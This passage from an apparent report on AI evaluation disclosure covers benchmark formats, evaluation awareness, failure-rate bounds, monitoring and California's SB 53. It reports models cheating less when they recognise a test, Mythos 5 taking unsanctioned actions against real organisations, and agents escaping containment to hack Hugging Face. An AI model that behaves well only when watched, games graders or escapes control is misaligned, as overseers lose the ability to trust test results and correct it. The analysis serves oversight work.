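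The difficulty of the virology test, in which a model has to find problems in laboratory procedures, depends on the answer format. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped to develop the test, recommends requiring the model to select every correct answer. OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model selects a single correct answer.

| Format | o1 (older model) | o3 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
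| Select one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Select all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

On the recommended format, o3 scored nine points higher than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory, but OpenAI's figures alone suggest that o3 was no better.

The easier format can hide a difference because a model that spots one fault gets full marks, even if it would have missed two others. Guessing also works better. On a question with five options, a random guess has a one in five chance of being right if there is a single correct answer, but only a one in 31 chance if the model must pick exactly the right set. Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score possible on the easier version. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

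OpenAI's report disclosed that the test was single-choice, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later. The disclosure was truthful and specific, but it still left readers with the wrong impression because they could not know what a harder format would show. STREAM requires companies to point out any departure from a benchmark's recommended method, which would at least warn readers. It also requires them to report results under other important test conditions or to state that they did not test any. OpenAI would have needed to publish results for both formats to correct the impression.

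The same problem affects a chart that Reed and colleagues made themselves. They added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. But the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the bars will overestimate the model.

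### Why companies withhold details

Companies have some good reasons for leaving details out of their reports. A detailed question about a pathogen might show an attacker which step matters most, and a full account of elicitation might reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which could answer them from memory. Some elicitation methods are also commercially valuable.

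These reasons don't justify withholding everything. A company can publish a question with the name of the pathogen and the key steps removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, and readers can still see what kind of answer the test requires. The risk of leakage from a single example is also small. Anthropic could have published one of its 33 questions and left it out of future scores.

For details that really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. The item then counts as met under STREAM. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives other readers less information than the details would. If the institute states only that the elicitation "followed best practice", readers have to trust its idea of best practice. It would be more useful if the institute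 repeated the test and published its own score.

Some outside testers already publish their own findings. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and has published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI. SecureBio follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and adds its own principles. Outside testers can report a problem that the company's own report leaves out, if the company gives them enough access.

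### Reporting across the industry

The three models from spring 2025 are now old. Reed and colleagues thought model reports were becoming more detailed, but larger surveys are less encouraging.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of their products. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But most companies included in both years also lost points, including OpenAI, which lost 14, and Meta, which lost 29. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company could satisfy nearly all the indicators.

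Companies published the results of many tests but said little about how they ran them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so some high scores may partly reflect memorised answers.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger collection, released in June, of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to repeat it, which for ordinary tests were the temperature and the maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

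Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may be in documents not included in the database, so the real gap could be smaller.

For 98.2% of all pairs of a model and a measure, results came from only one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues use for a notable difference. Unreported differences in settings could explain much of this disagreement.

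*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, tried to fit a model's public test results onto a short card. The researchers found 13 benchmark scores for Gemini Flash 2.0 but could not establish the measure or prompting method for any of them. In the documents they examined, Google mentioned a safety review but published no specific findings. The researchers found no safety results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

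The OLMo 2 paper reports a safety score of 80.6, averaged over six sets of questions. A model could get this average by scoring about 97 on five of the sets and zero on the sixth. If the sixth were the set about false statements, the average would hide the zero from a reader concerned about honesty.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance on testing that the US standards institute published for comment in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns testers against claiming more than a benchmark can support. There was no sign of a final version by early December.

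In November the institute followed it with a draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In an uplift study, people attempt a difficult task with and without help from an AI model. STREAM doesn't yet fully cover these studies, although they can resemble real misuse more closely than a set of questions does.

### From virology to honesty

Most of this guidance concerns what a model can do. Smith reports that the January draft describes benchmarks as best suited to structured, verifiable and stable tasks, and less suited to subjective ones. Experts can check the answer to a virology question, but to test whether a model is honest or follows instructions, someone first has to decide what counts as a failure.

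Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about medicines. Four of its answers contain a false statement, and another 15 are accurate but leave out a serious side effect. A developer that counts only false statements would report a 4% failure rate, while one that also counts misleading omissions would report 19%. Even the four false answers may not be dishonest, since the model may just have repeated a mistake from its training text.

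Obedience raises a similar problem. Suppose a bank's system prompt tells a model to reply only in English, and a customer asks it to reply in Spanish. The model can't follow both instructions, so testers can't score its reply for obedience until the developer has decided whose instructions come first. A public statement of goals, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, could supply that rule.

STREAM's grading criteria then matter more than they do for virology. Readers need the marking instructions, some marked examples and a measure of how often graders agreed. If another model did the marking, they also need to know whether people checked its marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automatic graders can recognise models from their own family and give them higher scores. This could have affected OpenAI's *Model Spec* scores, since one GPT-5 model graded another. A comparison with human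 graders would help show whether it did.

Elicitation also needs a different approach. When testers look for a dangerous ability, they want the best performance they can get, because one good answer may be enough to help an attacker. A model that can be honest is much less reassuring. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a certain question honestly each time, independently of its other answers. Testers who ask five times could report any of these figures:

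| What the testers count | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one honest answer in five | 99.8% |
| Average share of honest answers | 70% |
| All five answers honest | 17% |

A developer testing a model's honesty should report the average result under ordinary conditions, and report separately the results under conditions that might make the model less honest, such as an insistent user or a system prompt that rewards sales. Only the "best of five" figure would be seriously misleading if reported alone.

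Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports repeated testing. Its researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. They note that one model may always fail on the same tasks while another with the same average fails unpredictably, and that users can plan around only the first model's failures. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

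The Princeton researchers also checked full transcripts of a customer-service test for rule violations. The most common were incorrect charges or refunds, which did not show up in the final accuracy scores. This check is close to a test of obedience, and it worked because the researchers had written down the rules beforehand.

The other main criteria transfer with fewer changes.

| Criterion | Virology | Honesty or obedience |
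|---|---|---|
| Number of questions and confidence interval | Needed | Needed in the same form |
| Active safeguards | Refusal training and filters | Also the system prompt and any other instructions |
| Comparator | Human experts | The previous version or a rival model |
| Example questions | Partly redacted | Usually publishable in full |
| Results that would overturn the conclusion | A score above a set level | A failure rate above a set level for each behaviour |

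Human experts are a less useful baseline for measuring a model's honesty, because people flatter each other too. A comparison with the model's previous version, such as OpenAI's sycophancy scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, is easier to interpret.

The case for secrecy is also weaker, because a test question about a bad business plan doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Prompts that reliably make a model disobey its operator are an exception, because attackers could use them. Leakage is still a problem, because a model trained on the published questions could do well on them and still flatter users about everything else. Developers could publish a random sample of the questions, keep the rest private and replace them regularly.

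Dishonesty is harder to rule out than an ability. If a model tries its best and fails easy virology questions, it probably can't answer much harder ones. But a model that is honest about 200 facts may still be dishonest about its own mistakes, or may behave better because it recognises the test. A good result on an honesty test therefore supports only a narrow conclusion, but a developer can state in advance which bad results would stop a release.

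## Tests that the model recognises as tests

A risk equation gives the same answer whether or not somebody is validating it. A language model, however, responds to all the text it receives, which may suggest that it is being tested. If the model then behaves differently, its score won't describe how it treats ordinary users. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested.

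Every performance item in the checklists depends on the assumption that behaviour in the test resembles behaviour in use. This assumption can fail for a risk equation because the patients or the hospitals differ, as in Bogotá, and outsiders can look for those differences. A language model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

### How well models tell tests from real use

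One way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to show it transcripts of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and have it classify them. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 500 chat conversations and 37 open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. The best model reached an AUC of 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Human judges in the 2025 study had reached an AUC of 0.819.

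Some of that apparent skill had little to do with recognising tests. When Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which the text's format and purpose varied separately, the best AUC was 0.622, and two models that had scored 0.676 and 0.644 fell to about 0.5.

Newer and larger models are far better at telling tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in each of six groups of tests, and mislabelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests.

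A model that can tell, when asked, whether a transcript comes from a test may never ask itself that during a task. The same researchers therefore used automatic monitors to read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. The table covers three of the six groups. The scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it games the scoring rule.

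| What the researchers counted | Real conversations | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | A coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 called it a test when asked | 5.38% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Its reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Its reasoning discussed how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

OpenAI could truthfully report that evaluation awareness in the scheming tests was 27%, 62% or 100%.

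### Whether awareness changes the results

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the sentence warned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Stating that the situation was real lowered compliance more than the grader warning did, so the drop after the warning doesn't show that these models behave well only in tests.

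Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents on long tasks handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did less well in the tests, which is the opposite of the usual worry. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Giving it a purpose for the test made a large difference, and correct and incorrect purposes moved the results in opposite directions.

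A single figure for how often a model suspects it is being tested therefore leaves out what kind of test it thinks it is in, which *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting.

The effect can also change quickly from one version to the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable models sometimes cheat. Adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

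### What developers and testers have disclosed

OpenAI has written that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 as examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its argument the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had scored close to zero for evaluation awareness but were not far behind American ones by June.

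Anthropic published a more specific figure with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, after running automated audits of the model's behaviour and using interpretability tools to examine its internal state. In 43% of the audits, the internal evidence suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the model report gives little or no idea of the direction or size of the change in Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

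The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 43%, because the two organisations ran different tests and AISI counted all cases in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted only those in which that possibility seemed to matter.

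### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a model completes n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. By the same rule, the bank's 300 clean drafts gave an upper bound of 1%, and 3,000 clean trials would give 0.1%.

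The rule of three requires independent and representative trials. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 trials, but they provide much less information about other questions than 3,000 different questions would. Evaluation awareness can make trials unrepresentative. Suppose the model considers that it may be in a test in 96% of the trials, as Mythos 5.2 did, and hardly ever does so in ordinary use. In the worst case, those trials provide no information about ordinary use. That leaves 120 informative trials out of 3,000, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3/120, or 1 in 40. The developer would need 75,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000.

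The worst case is one end of a range. Let k be the failure rate in suspicious trials divided by the failure rate in the others. Each suspicious trial is then worth k ordinary ones, so the bound on the failure rate in use becomes:

3 / (120 + 2,880 × k)

| Effect of suspicion on failures | k | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The model never fails when suspicious | 0 | 1 in 40 |
| As large as the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating | 0.21 | 1 in 240 |
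| As large as the drop in Fable 5.1's cheating | 0.93 | 1 in 930 |
| No effect | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The model fails twice as often when suspicious | 2 | 1 in 1,960 |

The two middle values of k come from one cheating task and may not hold for other behaviours. But they show that a suspicion rate of 96% can either barely affect the result or ruin it, depending on k, which developers rarely publish.

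k is probably above zero in most cases, for two reasons. A model may write that a request could be a test without believing that it is one, and then decide to treat it as real. A model that does believe it is being tested may also behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic states this consistency as a goal in its published principles for Claude, in a passage that cheema quotes, but a stated goal can't establish the value of k.

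Even 1 in 40 is too favourable in one respect, because it holds only if the 120 remaining trials resemble real use and the model never suspected a test without writing so. If those trials were mostly short, easy tasks, 120 clean results would be weak evidence about anything harder.

### Bad results from suspicious models

A bad result still matters when a model suspects it is being tested, even though that suspicion is a reason to discount a good result. AISI tested Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, 95% confidence interval about 11% to 35%).

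Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the exercise in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned that the people affected were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that was wrong about this once could be wrong again in a customer's network.

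Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but it may not if the models behaved better because they recognised the test. Better scores on the same test can't show which explanation is right.

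### Reporting suspicion beside each result

The easiest remedy is to publish the rate of suspicion with every result. That rate alone helps readers little, as the table of bounds shows, so developers should also report separate failure rates for trials with and without suspicion. Suppose a model fails 5 times in 3,000 trials, or 0.17%. If all five failures occur in the 120 trials without suspicion, the failure rate in those trials is 4.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8% to 9.4%. Another developer's model could have the same overall rate but fail equally often in both groups.

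This comparison may be confounded, because trials in which the model is suspicious may also differ from the others in other ways. For example, stranger tasks may raise more suspicion and also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen avoided this problem by changing only what they told the model about the test. Developers could do the same with a sample of their own tests and publish the difference in results.

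The item should also specify how to measure suspicion, because otherwise a developer can choose the lowest of several true figures. A rate based on written reasoning could fall without the model having fewer suspicions, if it stops writing them down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

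This item loosely resembles TRIPOD's item on differences between development and evaluation data. A version for language models might read: "State how the test conditions differed from ordinary use, how often the model suspected a test, how you measured this, and how often it failed with and without suspicion." The first part is uninformative by itself, since any developer can write that the tests were as realistic as possible. The numbers limit what a developer can claim if the developer also publishes the method.

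### Tests built from real conversations

Another remedy is to build the test from real conversations so that it looks like real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A new model that OpenAI had not yet released then wrote the next reply, and automatic graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers used the failure rate among these replies to forecast the rate after release.

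GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of such transcripts as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real conversations. That removes most of the measurable difference in awareness, but it doesn't prove that behaviour is the same.

The researchers could check the calibration of their forecasts because they ran the same graders on real conversations after release. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

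Overall, the forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The largest error was for replies in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which the researchers think they can fix.

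Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, when a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one in only 11.6% of cases. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code and other information, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

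OpenAI has also built tests from failures that occurred while it was using a long-running model internally. It reports that improving the model on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, but the tests cover only kinds of failure someone had already noticed.

Even a highly realistic test can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If no failures appear, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million, which would still allow up to 300 failures a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

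OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get evidence from real usage because the conversations are private. But Williams and colleagues also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is better than I would expect from chats with models as old as GPT-3.5, and it gives outsiders a usable but cruder version of the test.

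### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real conversations avoids the problem of representativeness because it counts failures where they happen. A hospital does the same when it compares EuroSCORE II's predictions with deaths among its own patients. But monitoring finds a bad reply only after someone has received it.

A clean record also depends on how many failures the monitor can catch. If it catches a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(r × n), so a monitor that misses half of failures doubles the bound. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

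Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that the number of incidents found can depend on which transcripts are searched. Most of the records it describes came from tests and training rather than customers. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. That search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

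A useful disclosure item would therefore require the number of conversations checked, the share of known failures that the monitor catches, and the failure rate it found. If the developer had also published a forecast before release, readers could compare it with the observed rate. They would still have to trust the developer's count, since they can't see the conversations.

### Measurements inside the network

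The last remedy is to look for signs of awareness in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic tried this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The researchers identified features, or patterns of activation, that had become more prominent during alignment training. Several were associated with fake, suspicious or fictional content. When the researchers suppressed some of these features, the model less often mentioned being tested, and it misbehaved more.

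Some of Sonnet 4.5's good results therefore probably depended on recognising the tests. The experiment doesn't show how much worse the model behaved with real users. Suppressing a feature for suspicious content might also make a model worse at spotting a fraudulent request, which would increase bad behaviour for a different reason. Comparing the effect with that of random changes to the model helps rule out general damage. Nayan and colleagues did this in small models and found that changing the signal for tests altered the results on three tasks, while random changes did not.

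A linear probe is a simpler tool, which uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to estimate whether a text comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports AUCs above 0.7 for probes in all six models it examined. Nayan and colleagues' probes stayed above 0.98 on rewritten prompts, even though the models' answers about those prompts were worse than guessing. A probe can therefore detect a distinction that a model's answers don't reveal, which makes it a useful check on rates taken from written reasoning.

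The probe is itself a small prediction model, like the smoking equation, and needs the same disclosures. Readers should know which texts its developers used, how well it ranks new ones, and whether anyone has tested it elsewhere. Nayan and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary probes mostly track the format of a prompt, and that choosing training examples more carefully recovers a real signal. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* raises the deeper problem that checking a probe requires data from real use, which testers don't have before release.

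Interpretability can replace readable parameters only to a small extent. Researchers can use it to check a narrow claim about a particular model, such as that a signal for tests was present in 43% of audits, and anyone with access to the weights, which for a closed model usually means the developer, can repeat the measurement. But a probe's coefficients apply to activations, which have no plain meaning like age or previous surgery, and they describe only one of a great many signals. Unlike a term missing from a regression, which rules out an effect, a probe that finds no sign of awareness is inconclusive, because the model may represent awareness in a way the probe doesn't measure.

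## California's frontier AI law and outside review of company risk reports

Outsiders can't look inside a closed model, so they have to take the developer's word for what it found there and for much else in a model report. Even a well-designed reporting item is useless if the developer leaves it blank, and it misleads readers if the answer is false. Journals do little to check the answers, as the *PLOS ONE* experiment showed. Under a California law, SB 53, courts can now fine the largest AI developers for false or missing answers.

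### What SB 53 makes developers publish

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model could do this by, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for recognising dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using models internally.

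With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Model reports are therefore partly compulsory, though the law doesn't require the testing details listed in STREAM.

A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The rule covers blog posts as well as the required documents. But a statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content had an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier. If the company had stated during those months that the classifiers had no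 gaps, the statement would have been false but probably not a violation.

A developer can also break the law by leaving out answers. It must publish the required documents and report serious incidents. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full text for five years.

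The law does much less about vague answers. A large developer must follow its own framework, so a specific promise becomes enforceable. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives useful help on more than 5 of 100 weapons tasks, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards". If each releases a model that helps with 20 of the tasks, the first has broken the law and the second may not have. Developers therefore have a legal reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

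The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on liability.

A fine also depends on somebody discovering a false statement, and employees are the people most likely to know. SB 53 mainly protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and notices that a published risk figure is wrong might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

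### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, developers instead send the full documents to a regulator and publish much less.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way of complying with the binding AI Act |
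| Published documents | Framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where they are needed to reduce risk |
| Redaction | Allowed, with a description | Much the same | Not in the regulator's copy, except for national security |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluators | Developer describes their role | Much the same | Normally required |
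| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's version is stricter on vague answers. A developer that signs the chapter must give the regulator, the AI Office, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. None of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues graded against STREAM contained an example question. But the samples go to officials, so other readers learn about them only if the officials act or the company publishes them.

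Illinois has gone further than California and New York on outside checks. Its new law requires an annual independent audit, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026).

### A hack that nobody had to report

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its frontier AI law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho that the veto was a mistake.

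SB 53 sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code calls for an initial report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt.

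An incident report to California may contain little detail. The official form must cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. LaRoche points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. SB 53's five-year retention rule applies to text removed from published documents, not to records of what a model did.

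Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and a patient dies. The developer could truthfully report that "a model took unauthorised actions, and we have corrected the fault". To check this, an investigator would need the model version, the system prompt, the agent's tools and the log of its actions. If the developer had routinely replaced the version and deleted the log, nobody could reproduce the events. TRIPOD-LLM recommends that medical researchers report the version and prompts even for a model that summarises letters, so it would be reasonable to make developers keep at least that information after a death.

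California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

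An incident can therefore lead to a lawsuit even if the developer had no duty to report it under SB 53. But this incident was already public, and a reporting duty matters most for incidents that people would not otherwise hear about. By early December there was no public sign of a fine under SB 53.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Officials still have to settle much of how the law will work, including which companies it covers, how detailed a company's framework must be and how to sort incident reports. The required level of detail probably matters most for disclosure, because a framework of general principles gives the state hardly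 anything to check.

Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical first step but want better information on serious incidents and more capacity for evaluation. They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (One of the 13 writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

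Part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to find faults in one model before its successor arrives. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

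In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall figure was above 2.

Staff at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed the private version. They calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

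A company whose research had sped up by a factor of 1.2 could have used the same public sentence, and so could one at 1.97, although the first would be far from the threshold and the second would practically have reached it. The sentence rules out a speedup clearly above 2, but readers can't tell from it how close to 2 the company is.

Anthropic would have a good defence against a claim that the sentence was misleading under SB 53, since the sentence matched its central estimate and the company thought the error was probably in the other direction. But readers of the public version could not have raised the question, because they didn't know what the private version contained.

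### What METR saw

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which included training metrics, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

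The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the released models could explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with progress otherwise continuing at the same pace. The unreleased models' scores make that explanation much harder to defend, and they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders can see when a model goes on sale, but they can't see how long staff had been using it to help build the next one.

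METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

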